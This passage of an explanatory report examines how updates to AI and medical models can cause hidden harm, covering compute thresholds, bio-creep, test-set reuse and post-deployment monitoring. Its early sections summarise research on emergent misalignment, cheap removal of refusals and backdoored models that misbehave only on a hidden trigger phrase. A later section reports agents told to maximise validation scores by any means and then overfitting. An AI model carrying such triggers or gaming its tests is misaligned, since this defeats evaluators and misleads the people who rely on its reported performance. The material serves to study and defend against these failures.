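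The fine-tune also used very little compute. If the 6,000 examples averaged 500 tokens each, they came to 3 million tokens. For a large model, a fine-tune on a billion tokens falls thousands of times short of the European Commission's one-third criterion, and this one would be over 300 times smaller still.

The number of altered weights is no better a measure of how far a model has changed. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect in a model with 14 billion weights using a rank-1 adapter, the smallest kind. With larger adapters and other training data, such as bad medical advice, up to 40 percent of answers were misaligned. Betley's team published an extended version of its work in *Nature* in January 2026, covering more models from OpenAI and Alibaba, and reported misaligned answers in up to 50 percent of cases.

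These experiments show that a small update can change behaviour widely, but not how often ordinary updates do so, because the researchers mostly chose data they expected to be harmful. Correcting a date format, for example, is unlikely to make a model behave harmfully on unrelated tasks. Still, a developer cannot tell from the size of an update whether it will change behaviour widely.

Behavioural measures can also miss a change. Betley's team trained some models to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. Those models often gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present, but did so less than 0.1 percent of the time when it was absent. An evaluator who did not know the phrase would have measured almost no change.

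### Using a proxy only to decide when to test

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that the threshold only decides when to test a model, and that nobody proposes to certify a model based on its compute. A crude trigger is acceptable if the unnecessary tests it causes are not too burdensome.

The reply works fairly well for dangerous capabilities. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic assumed that attackers might bypass a model's refusals, so it tested for these capabilities on versions without the safety training that could obscure them. Removing refusals with ten training examples would not have changed the result of such a test. Teaching a model to design weapons that it knew little about generally takes much more training, so the amount of compute used gives some warning. This warning is imperfect because relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, which Anthropic's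 *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations.

The reply fails for propensities, because a change that doesn't set off the alarm isn't tested. An update like those Qi and Betley studied would have raised effective compute by far less than fourfold.

Developers can deal with this by keeping compute, time and measured capability as triggers for expensive evaluations, such as trials with biologists, and running a cheaper set of behavioural tests on every update, regardless of its size. These tests easily find frequent failures. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo would have given the most harmful grade of answer to about 44 of 50 harmful requests, compared with one for the original. Finding rare failures takes many more requests, and tests may miss failures that depend on a hidden phrase no matter how many requests they include.

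### Calibrating a threshold

Pacchiardi and colleagues outline a study to test whether any proxy deserves more trust than this. Researchers would choose one method of modifying models, identify the quantities that describe it, and vary them systematically across several models. They would then measure how much each model's capability profile changed. If the quantities predicted that change well enough, a regulator could convert a limit on behavioural change into a limit on a quantity such as compute.

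The study's example is quantisation, which means storing weights with fewer digits. Researchers would compress GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B to 8, 6 and 4 bits and test each result. This would take few resources, and it would be a useful place to start because quantisation uses no training data, so a rule based on training data would not cover it. But all three models are small and old, and a relationship found in them might not hold for a frontier model.

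For fine-tuning, the study would also have to vary the content of the data while keeping the amount constant, because content can decide the outcome, as it did in Betley's control experiment. It would have to measure propensities as well as capabilities. Four models, four fine-tuning methods, five amounts of data and five kinds of content would give 400 updates to test, which a large developer or a government institute could manage.

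Researchers should report the share of seriously changed models that fall below each possible threshold, because a measure could have a good average correlation and still miss the few updates that matter most. To be 95 percent confident that a threshold misses fewer than one in 20 serious changes, they would need to test it on about 60 such changes, representative of those that occur in practice, and it would have to catch them all. Developers could improve the sample by contributing records of their own updates, including those they abandoned after testing.

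## Do small approved changes add up to a large loss?

Small approved changes can add up to a large loss when each version is compared only with the one it replaces. Suppose a developer may release any version whose accuracy is at most 2 percentage points below that of the previous version. A model that starts at 90 percent can fall to 70 percent after ten updates, even though each update stayed within the limit. If the developer instead compares each version with the original, accuracy cannot fall below 88 percent.

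Real tests have sampling error, so a developer who has to show that the loss is within the margin will rarely succeed with an update that is 2 points worse, but smaller losses pass easily. On a test of 10,000 cases where the old and new versions disagree 5 percent of the time, an update that is truly 1 point worse has about a 99 percent chance of passing, and ten such updates bring the model down to 80 percent. More test data would not help, because it would let the developer show that even a loss of 1.9 points is within the margin.

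Bad updates can also pass by chance when there is no margin. Suppose the developer has to show that each update is an improvement, but a worthless update has a 5 percent chance of passing. If the developer tries 20 independent worthless updates, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. A team that proposes one update a week would propose 20 in under five months.

### Bio-creep

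Drug researchers worry that a slightly worse drug will pass a trial against the standard treatment, become the new standard, and then serve as the comparator for a drug that is slightly worse still. They call the resulting decline "bio-creep". *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studied whether the same could happen under the change plans the FDA had just proposed.

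In this setting, a manufacturer proposes a new model at regular intervals and may propose anything, including harmful changes. Patient data with known outcomes keep arriving, and an automatic policy uses them to decide which models to approve. One model is an acceptable replacement for another if neither sensitivity nor specificity falls by more than 5 points and at least one rises.

That definition allows a series of acceptable updates to make the model worse overall. One update can lower sensitivity by 2.5 points and raise specificity by 1.25, and the next can raise sensitivity by 1.25 and lower specificity by 2.5. Each is acceptable compared with the version before it, but together they lower both measures by 1.25 points.

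The simplest policies are to never update the model, to approve every update, or to test each candidate against either the latest or the original version. Feng and colleagues also designed two policies that control errors over a whole series of updates.

The first, BAC (bad approval count), treats an approval as bad if the new version is unacceptable next to any earlier approved version. It compares each candidate with all of those versions, oldest first, and stops at the first failure. The number of comparisons needs no statistical correction, because a bad candidate has to get past at least one version that it should fail against. The policy also has an error budget. If aₜ is the error rate it allows for the candidate proposed at time t, then

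expected bad approvals in a window ≤ sum of aₜ over the window ≤ 0.2

A candidate's share of the budget becomes available again once its tests leave the window, which was 15 time points long in the simulations.

The second policy, BABR (bad approval and benchmark ratios), lets the manufacturer earn extra budget whenever an approved version proves better than the last "benchmark" on at least one measure and no worse on the other. If every approval earned budget instead, a manufacturer could accumulate it by switching back and forth between two models that are acceptable replacements for each other.

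The guarantees hold no matter how the manufacturer chooses its proposals, but they require a stable patient population and tests on newly collected data. They also apply to each window separately, so BAC could allow two or three bad approvals over 200 time points.

The table gives average sensitivity over 50 simulated runs. Specificity followed much the same pattern.

| Policy | Proposals slowly get worse: final sensitivity | Proposals improve, then alternately worsen and improve: final sensitivity | Model retrained on growing data: average sensitivity over the run |
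|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | Falls to guessing | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Compare with the latest version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

When the proposals exploited the loophole, comparing each one with the latest version reduced sensitivity and specificity by about 7 points each. Comparing with the original prevented nearly all of that loss. But it did badly in the second scenario, because the original was weak. Once the manufacturer had improved on it, later updates could lose most of the improvement and still beat the original. BAC did well in both scenarios because it compares each candidate with every approved version, including the best one.

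### What strict policies cost

In the retraining scenario, nearly every proposed update was an improvement, so stricter policies mostly delayed the gains. Every policy that allowed updates ended at about 95 percent sensitivity, but the stricter ones took longer to reach it. Over the whole run, BAC would have missed 97 more of every 1,000 cases of disease than a policy of approving everything.

Most of that drop came from testing updates at all. A manufacturer that tested each update only against the latest version, with no control over the series, averaged only 84.0 percent. BAC's extra protection lowered the average by another 1.5 points. That seems reasonable for a medical device, though it would be harder to justify where a bad version is easy to notice and reverse.

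Feng and colleagues also simulated a manufacturer whose every proposal was 4 points better on both measures. Average sensitivity over the run was 79.0 percent when everything was approved, 77.1 when candidates had to beat the latest version, and 75.3 under BAC. (Their text mentions a 4 percent gap between the final models under two of the policies, but their table shows almost none.)

A policy of this kind cannot run forever, because with an unlimited window the error budget is never replenished and eventually even good updates have almost no chance of being approved. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts conduct a full review every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic policy.

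The guarantees also fail when the patient population changes enough to alter which model is better. In a simulation of such a change, BAC averaged 68.7 percent sensitivity, compared with 71.2 percent for never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses this problem and notes that the earlier methods control errors only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. This limitation matters because a changing population is one of the main reasons to update a medical model.

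### When updates start to fit the test

Good test data are expensive, so developers often reuse them. Suppose a developer tries 100 variants of a model on 1,000 test cases, and each variant disagrees with the current model on 5 percent of them. Even if no variant is better, the luckiest will score about 1.8 percentage points higher. The developer releases it, tries 100 variants of that version on the same cases, and again picks the one with the highest score. The recorded score rises while real performance stays the same or falls. This is worse than an ordinary testing error because the developer relies on that score to detect a decline.

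In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) simulated a search through 100 candidate upgrades, all slightly too harmful to release. Testing every candidate on the same data at the usual 5 percent error rate led to the release of a harmful one in 97.5 percent of trials. Correcting for the number of candidates cut that to 3 percent. The correction assumes that the developer chose all the candidates before seeing any results, which developers usually don't do.

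Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, dealt with developers who adapt to earlier results. Four of the six authors worked at the FDA. They first simulated a developer who tried to exploit a test set of 100 cases. The starting model was already the best possible, so all 50 proposed changes were for the worse. A rule that tested each change at a 10 percent error rate approved at least one of them in 75 percent of runs. By the end it reported that the model's AUC had risen by at least 0.02, when it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it.)

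Their remedy is to tell the developer only whether each update passed. After one test there are two possible histories, after two tests there are four, and so on. For any given history, the developer's next proposal does not depend on the test data in any other way. A series of 15 updates therefore involves at most

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁴ = 32,767

different tests, and a statistician can correct for all of them. If the developer saw exact scores, the number of possible histories would be far larger.

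The standard correction, called Bonferroni, divides the permitted error rate equally among the tests. Here each test would get about 3 in a million, so only very large improvements would pass. Feng and colleagues make later tests less strict by passing on an approved update's share of the permitted error rate. This is valid because the guarantee limits the chance of making any error at all. A correct approval uses up none of that chance, and if the approval was wrong, the guarantee has already failed. They also account for successive versions making similar mistakes, and they give a further advantage to developers who write down an update plan beforehand and stay close to it.

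In a simulation with 800 test cases and mostly good updates, Bonferroni approved an average of two out of 15 possible updates. The new methods approved 4.5 to 5.5, and the best of them ended with an AUC of 0.80 instead of 0.75. The methods ranked in the same order on intensive-care records, where the task was to predict dangerously low blood pressure.

### AI agents that tune to the test

The problem is more pressing now that AI agents propose changes far faster than people do. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a language model improve a program that classifies forest cover. Each of the 200 rounds had up to eight candidates and used the same 2,000 test cases. The usual rule, keeping the best-scoring candidate, led to 75 false promotions over 30 runs, nearly one in five of all promotions.

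Sun and colleagues' method, REUSE, also reveals only the decision. It gives each candidate an error allowance of

α × w × v / (H × K)

where α is the total allowance, w and v are shares that shrink as rounds and promotions accumulate, K is the number of candidates per round, and H is the number of possible histories. Promotions are rare, which keeps H manageable. In round 100, after two promotions, it is 4,851 × 8², or about 310,000. REUSE made no false promotions and improved accuracy by 7.02 points, against 7.04 for the usual rule. A Bonferroni correction also avoided false promotions but gained only 2.35 points, probably because REUSE allows more error in the early rounds, when large gains are available.

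*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) found that research agents on eight machine-learning datasets did at least as well when told only whether they had beaten their previous best as when they saw the score. That result helps answer developers who may object that a bare pass or fail gives them too little to work with. But even this limited feedback weakens the guarantee that measured accuracy is close to true accuracy. With 5,000 test cases and 50 submissions, the possible gap between the two grows from 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh. The paper's tighter calculation can roughly halve these figures, but a margin of 2 points would still mean little by the seventh improvement.

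Bertran and colleagues also note that machine-learning researchers have reused famous benchmarks for years with surprisingly little harm. They attribute this to successful methods being simple enough to describe in a few words, which leaves little room to fit the quirks of a test set. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) cites another reason, which is that models trained for the same benchmark tend to give similar answers. How much harm reuse does still depends on how developers behave. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means, the validation score was more than 10 percent better than the score on fresh data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

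Reusing test cases may be especially risky for safety tests, because developers want a separate result for each kind of harm. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that the number of test cases needed for safe reuse can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. A developer could use one set of cases to find out why an update fails and a second, sealed set only to decide whether to release it.

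Engineers already reuse benchmarks heavily in their ordinary work. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) draws on 574 past runs of the benchmark for a single data-analysis agent at Meta. The company now uses fixed subsets of the questions to save money. These subsets work well for spotting a sudden failure, but if engineers keep acting on the scores, their updates may come to suit those particular questions.

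### Which version do real rules compare with?

For change control plans, the FDA asks for comparisons with both the original device and the latest version. This prevents the slide from 90 to 70 percent but does not protect improvements. A device that has risen from 90 to 95 percent can still fall to 93, 91, 89 and then 88 without ever scoring more than 2 points below either the original or the version before it. Also comparing each update with the best version so far would stop the decline at 93.

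Fixed minimums, like those in the plan for the lung-scan software Fibresolve, also limit the total loss, because they stay the same when the model changes. But Fibresolve's minimums were well below version 1's results, so a series of updates could still lower both sensitivity and specificity by several points.

Language model developers mostly choose which earlier model to compare a new one with. Anthropic compared Claude Opus 5 with Fable 5, and then Opus 5.5 with Opus 5. If a new model can comply with an extra 0.2 percent of harmful requests and still count as "broadly comparable" to the last one, the rate could rise from 0.2 to 2.2 percent over ten releases without any one comparison causing alarm. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports offer some protection because they assess the risk of each public model, not only how it differs from the last one. The company's 2025 policy did count cumulative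 change, but it measured that change in compute and months rather than in harmful answers.

Newer statistical methods do not necessarily close this gap. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) spreads one error budget over an unlimited series of updates. With a total of 5 percent, the first update might get 3 percent and the tenth 0.03 percent, so the sum never exceeds 5 percent. Balachandran writes that this rules out bio-creep. It does rule out an accumulation of lucky passes, but each update is certified only to be less than some tolerance worse than the current version. With a tolerance of 2 points, ten updates could all be correctly certified and still add up to a loss of nearly 20 points.

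*Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) comes closer to tracking the total. Before training, the developer declares which inputs an update is meant to affect. An audit then measures what share of answers change elsewhere, called leakage. After several updates, the share of answers outside every declared area that differ from the original model's cannot exceed the sum of the leakages. Like a running total of L1 distances, this sum can overstate the change but not understate it. It also stops being useful fairly soon, because the limit reaches 100 percent after 20 updates with 5 percent leakage each.

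Comparing the newest version directly with the original is more informative, and it is the only way to get a total that allows for updates cancelling out. A developer has to keep a test constant to follow a trend but replace it to avoid overfitting. Running the original, best and newest versions on the same fresh cases meets both needs. The developer must keep the old versions in working order to do this, which may be impossible for a company that rents its model from a vendor.

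Few rules require anyone to total the losses from successive changes. The FDA advises manufacturers to publish new performance figures after each change. If they do, a hospital could in principle compare the new figures with the original ones, as long as the test patients were similar. The EU has not yet settled how accumulated changes count for either general-purpose models or high-risk systems. Aviation is further along in dealing with accumulated changes, through its Changed Product Rule.

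### If most updates are improvements

A developer can reply that updates generally make models better, so a few bad ones hardly matter. Sun and colleagues' experiment supports this. The usual rule made 75 false promotions but ended with performance equal to that of the method that made none, because the gains from good updates far exceeded the losses from bad ones.

The reply is most convincing when the gains are large. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tested updates that had appeared to improve conventional prediction models, including clinical ones, on validation data. Between 12.5 and 25.6 percent of the updates brought no improvement on new data. This happened with 38 to 64 percent of updates whose apparent gain was half a point or less, but with at most 4 percent of those whose apparent gain exceeded 2 points. Mature products tend to improve in small steps, so the reply is less convincing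 for them.

Sunaryono's remedy is to choose an update on one part of the data, test it on another, and accept it only if the lower end of the estimated gain exceeds a minimum. This cut the share of false improvements to 1.7 percent or less and made the average gain per accepted update 1.8 to 3.1 times as large. But a strict test can reject every update. In Zhang and colleagues' trials on images of handwritten digits, their test kept the old model every time because there was too little data to certify a new one.

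An average gain can also hide losses for particular users. When Usama and Qadir fine-tuned a small Qwen model on medical questions, its accuracy on other subjects rose by 1.1 percentage points. But 9.9 percent of its answers on those subjects changed, and the published rates imply that about 3.3 percent of all the answers went from right to wrong.

General upgrades do not improve every task. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured how well successive models graded essays. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, scores rose by roughly 0.04 from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5, then fell by roughly 0.11 with Sonnet 4.6. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found that new versions in six model families got some judgements about search results wrong that older versions had got right, although minor updates could be more stable.

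So the reply works for abilities that developers are trying to improve and measure on fresh data. It is much weaker for safety behaviour that an update was not meant to change. Training a model to write better code does not also train it to refuse malware requests, so there are no steady gains to offset any losses in refusal. Later improvements also do not make up for a single catastrophic failure.

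## Can monitoring detect harmful change in time?

A model that passed every test before release still needs monitoring once it is in use. Monitoring limits harm only if it raises an alarm before many people have relied on the failing model.

### Harmful and harmless shifts

A model's results can get worse through covariate shift (a change in the inputs), concept drift (a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome) or a change to the model itself. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the first two with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening complication of infection, from a patient's age. If a hospital starts to see more young adults, the predictions should stay good, because the training data included many young adults and their risk is low and easy to predict. If it starts to see patients much older than those in the training data, the predictions may fail.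 If a new microbe makes children severely ill, the predictions for children become wrong even though the mix of ages has not changed.

An alarm based only on patients' ages could go off for the young adults, who pose no problem, and would miss the new microbe. People are also poor at guessing which shifts matter. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) trained a small network on clean images of handwritten digits and then fed it distorted ones. Moving the digit within the image looks less harmful than blurring it or drawing a zigzag across it, but of the three, only moving it consistently pushed the error rate past their limit.

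Input alarms are still useful because they don't need outcome data, so they can go off on the day the new patients arrive. An alarm is a reason to investigate, but it is seldom enough to justify withdrawing a model.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can easily detect a change in the model itself by rerunning stored cases and comparing the answers. Detecting a change is harder for customers who access the model over the internet.

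### A test that engineers can check after every case

The more direct approach is to track errors. An ordinary statistical test is designed for one look at a fixed number of cases. If engineers repeat it as each result comes in, every repeat adds another chance of a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a conventional test with a 10 percent false-alarm rate and found that continuous checking quickly raised the rate above 10 percent.

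A sequential test avoids this by treating monitoring as a bet. Suppose a hospital tolerates an error rate of 8 percent. It starts with a score of 1, multiplies the score by 1.92 after each error and by 0.92 after each correct result, and raises the alarm if the score ever reaches 20. When the true error rate is 8 percent, the average multiplier is

0.08 × 1.92 + 0.92 × 0.92 = 1

so the bet is fair. A gambler who starts a fair game with 1 dollar, and cannot go into debt, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The hospital can therefore check the score after every patient, for as long as it likes, with at most a 5 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm.

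If the true error rate is 15 percent, the score tends to grow. Its logarithm rises by an average of

0.15 × ln 1.92 + 0.85 × ln 0.92 ≈ 0.027

per case, and it has to reach ln 20, which is about 3. Detection therefore takes roughly 110 labelled cases, meaning cases for which the hospital knows the right answer. By then the model has made about 16 errors instead of the 9 that the hospital would have tolerated.

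These multipliers suit a jump in the error rate to about 15 percent. If the rate rises only to 10 percent, the score tends to shrink and the alarm may never sound. Multipliers of 1.25 and 0.978 would detect that smaller change, but only after about 1,200 cases. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) derives an expected delay for another method that also shrinks as the harm grows. Engineers who don't know how large a change to expect can spread their stake over several bets, as Prinster and colleagues do.

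A long period of good performance can also delay detection. After 1,000 cases at an 8 percent error rate, the score would typically be so close to zero that a jump to 15 percent would take about another 1,000 cases to detect. Engineers can fix this by starting a new test at every case and raising the alarm when any test reaches the threshold. With so many tests, a false alarm will eventually occur, so the guarantee becomes a minimum average time between false alarms. A threshold of 20 guarantees an average of only 20 cases between them. Raising the threshold to 20,000 makes false alarms tolerably rare, and detecting the jump to 15 percent then takes about 370 cases.

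### Two methods and their results

The hospital in this example knows what error rate to tolerate. Podkopaev and Ramdas address the more common case, in which developers can only estimate the original error rate. Their method raises an alarm when the lower limit on the current rate exceeds the upper limit on the original rate plus a tolerance. In one of their simulations, 1,000 test cases left an uncertainty of about 2.5 percentage points, and the tolerance was 5 points. The error rate would have to rise by about 7.5 points to set off the alarm reliably, so a real increase of 6 points could go undetected for a long time.

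Prinster and colleagues' method ranks each new case's prediction error against those of past cases. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, and the method's main score grows as evidence accumulates that they are not. A second score tracks evidence of changes in the inputs alone. When that score grows, the method gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones, which lets it adapt to a mild shift. If the main score still reaches its threshold, the shift was too severe to adapt to. If it does so while the input score stays low, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed.

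On three datasets in which that relation changed, the method took an average of 116, 190 and 173 cases to raise an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method took 537, 603 and 803. An older betting method without the reweighting was just as fast as the new one, so the main advance is in avoiding needless alarms. In one test, the inputs shifted in a way that did no damage, and only the older method raised an alarm. (Prinster and colleagues later corrected a theorem in the paper after Claude Opus 5 helped them find a gap in it. The experiments were unaffected.)

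What an alarm shows matters as well as how quickly it comes. An alarm from Podkopaev and Ramdas's method is evidence that the error rate has passed a stated limit, which is closer to what a regulator needs to know than evidence that the pattern of errors has changed.

Whether 116 cases is soon enough depends on how much harm an error does. For a model that sorts routine scans, it probably is. But suppose a hospital tolerates one catastrophic error in 10,000 cases and the true rate rises to one in 1,000. With well-chosen multipliers and a threshold of 20, the alarm would sound only after about 2,000 to 3,000 labelled cases, including at least two catastrophic errors.

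### Late outcomes and small groups

All these methods require knowing which predictions were wrong. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test stays valid when outcomes arrive late, but its alarm is delayed too. Suppose a model predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days, and it handles 20 patients a day. If its error rate jumps from 8 to 15 percent, the 110 cases needed for an alarm arrive in under six days, but their outcomes take another 30. By the time of the alarm, the model has handled about 710 patients since the jump and made about 50 more errors than it would have at the old rate.

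Detecting a harmful change may take far longer in small groups of patients. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, one of the sites in a recent study of sepsis prediction, only 7 sepsis cases in about a year came from patients whose race the hospital recorded as "other". At that rate, a test that needed 110 sepsis cases from the group would take more than 15 years. Each additional group a hospital monitors also adds a chance of a false alarm. To keep the total chance at 5 percent across ten groups, the hospital could raise each group's threshold from 20 to 200, but each test would then need about 200 cases instead of 110.

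Pooling data from many hospitals would help, but it could hide a failure that occurs at only one of them.

### When treatment changes the outcome

Medical models are often meant to help prevent the outcome they predict, which can make a good model look bad. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will go into septic shock unless a doctor intervenes. A model flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100, so it catches 80 percent of cases and 40 percent of its alerts are correct. Doctors treat the flagged patients and prevent 60 cases of shock. The records now show 40 cases, of which the model flagged 20. The model therefore appears to catch only 50 percent of cases, with 10 percent of its alerts correct.

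Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) measured this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, using simulations of a model whose real accuracy never changed. When the share of patients receiving treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the model's apparent sensitivity differed from its true value by about 40 percent, and the apparent share of correct alerts differed by about 65 percent. They warn that hospitals could respond by updating or abandoning a model that works.

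One remedy is to withhold the model's output for a random group of patients, which yields outcome data the model has not influenced. This becomes hard to justify once doctors rely on the model to find patients who need help.

Another option is to monitor only the patients who received no extra treatment. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, worked out when this is valid. Untreated patients mostly have low predicted risks, so overall accuracy among them is misleading. Engineers should instead check whether patients with a given predicted risk still have the same rate of bad outcomes. This check works if doctors choose treatments using only the prediction and other recorded facts, or if any bias from unrecorded facts stays constant over time.

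The approach can take longer to detect deterioration when doctors trust the model more. In one of Feng and colleagues' simulations, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50 percent. When the model deteriorated mainly for high-risk patients, detection took much longer than with less trusting doctors, because few of those patients were left untreated. When it deteriorated equally for low-risk and high-risk patients, the doctors' trust made little difference.

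Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many bad outcomes the model prevented and add them back:

true share of correct alerts = observed share + prevented cases / alerts

In the example, this gives 0.10 + 60/200 = 0.40. The calculation recovered the true figures well in simulations, but a hospital has to estimate the number of prevented cases from the effect of treatment. This requires data on every factor that influences both who gets treated and who falls ill. If the hospital estimated 30 instead of 60, it would conclude that only 25 percent of alerts were correct. The method also covers only yes-or-no outcomes and models that make one prediction per patient.

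Retraining complicates monitoring further. After a large shift in Feng and colleagues' simulations, continual retraining delayed the typical alarm by 80 observations. After a small shift, retraining often restored the model's performance before the alarm went off, and fewer than half of the runs produced an alarm. That seems good, as long as the outcomes used for retraining are sound. On real surgical records, a locked model that predicted nausea after operations set off an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a continually retrained version's risk estimates stayed accurate. But if treatment has prevented the outcomes in the new data, a model could learn to rate patients who need treatment as low risk. According to *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, few developers of such models account for this.

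### Epic's sepsis model

The best-known case of late detection involves a sepsis model that Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, released in 2018. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, by Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan, reported an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalisations, where 0.5 is no better than chance. This was substantially worse than Epic had reported. An article listed by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute reports that the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67 percent, while raising alerts for 18 percent of hospitalisations.

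Those hospitalisations took place in 2018 and 2019, so other hospitals waited about two years to read the result. The two sets of figures differed partly because Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition relied on billing codes, which the team considered imprecise. A hospital that monitored the model using Epic's definition might have seen no problem.

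In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune to their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version, and was higher at every site. But with the alert threshold set to catch 60 percent of cases, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. The threshold score ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that used another hospital's threshold could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

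In this study, treatment could have made the model look better. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered both cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to order them, so a false alarm may be counted as correct. The effect was probably small, since the rate of sepsis stayed near its historical level and all four systems had already been using alerts from the first version. Still, a hospital cannot assume that treatment always biases its figures in the same direction.

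Healthcare organisations have also been slow to adopt the improved second version. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan results, 95 were using it and more than 100 were still using the first, according to Epic.

### How often anyone checks

Epic's model received unusual attention. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, states that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated, and that monitoring is rarely funded and even more rarely required by law. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models*, a review of AI for heart ultrasound, cites a study by Dolin and colleagues in which only about 9 percent of FDA-approved healthcare AI models had plans for surveillance after release. This figure is only a rough guide to practice, because hospitals may monitor models that lack such plans and manufacturers may neglect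 the plans they have. Neither publication estimates how many patients the lack of monitoring has harmed.

On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked the public for practical ways to measure how AI-enabled medical devices perform in the real world (Covington, *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). It asked how to detect, assess and reduce changes in performance over time. *FDA Looks for Real-World Performance Data on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (In Compliance Magazine) lists the topics, which include sources of data, what should trigger a response, and how people interact with the device. These are the right questions, but the FDA was still asking them years after it began authorising such devices. They became more pressing in 2026, when the FDA considered relying more on monitoring in a discussion paper on generative AI.

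### Silent changes behind an API

Companies often use a language model through an API, which sends requests to the provider's servers and returns the answers. The provider can retrain the model, compress it to save money or replace it without telling anyone. A customer can compare answers to the same request over time, but language models usually generate text partly at random, so different answers don't prove that the model has changed.

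Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole sets of answers. They send the same 20 to 25 prompts many times to the API and to a reference, which can be the original published weights or the same API at an earlier date. They then count the positions at which pairs of answers match and calculate

difference = average match within the reference + average match within the API − 2 × average match between them

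If both sets come from the same model, the result should be close to zero. If two answers from the same source match at 12 positions on average, and answers from different sources match at 9, the result is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. A statistical test then determines whether chance could explain it.

With ten answers per prompt and a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the test detected compressed or watermarked models 77.4 percent of the time in the median case. It also detected fine-tuning on computer code more than half the time, using only prompts about Wikipedia text. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints (points of access to a particular model) that offered Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, some by as much as an entirely different model's would. Liang co-founded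 Together AI, one of the nine providers in the audit, and its endpoints passed every test. Gao and colleagues disclosed this in the paper and released their code so that others can repeat the audit.

A cheaper method uses the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens, which some APIs return along with the answer. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x" and ask for one token. The probabilities fluctuate slightly even when the model stays the same, so the method compares averages over several requests. Chauvin and colleagues tested it on 290 altered versions of five small models, some with only one step of fine-tuning. In the table, AUC is the chance that an altered model produces a larger measured difference than an unaltered one.

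| Method | What the customer compares | AUC | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' test | 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |
| Algebra benchmark | Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Token probabilities | Probabilities for one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |

Gao and colleagues' test did worse here than in their own paper, partly because many of these changes were deliberately tiny. All three methods were poor at detecting fine-tuning with adapters.

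The token method is fast as well as cheap. Each comparison used ten samples from before a change and ten from after it, so a customer who samples once an hour would have the ten later samples within about ten hours of a change. But frequent checks produce more false alarms. A test with a 1 percent false-alarm rate, run every hour, would give about 88 false alarms a year for an endpoint that never changed.

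Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 real endpoints for more than four months. They found about 2.2 likely changes per endpoint per year at the provider Fireworks and about 0.8 at Chutes. But only 23 percent of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned the probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) addresses the rest with a method that uses only the first token of the answer.

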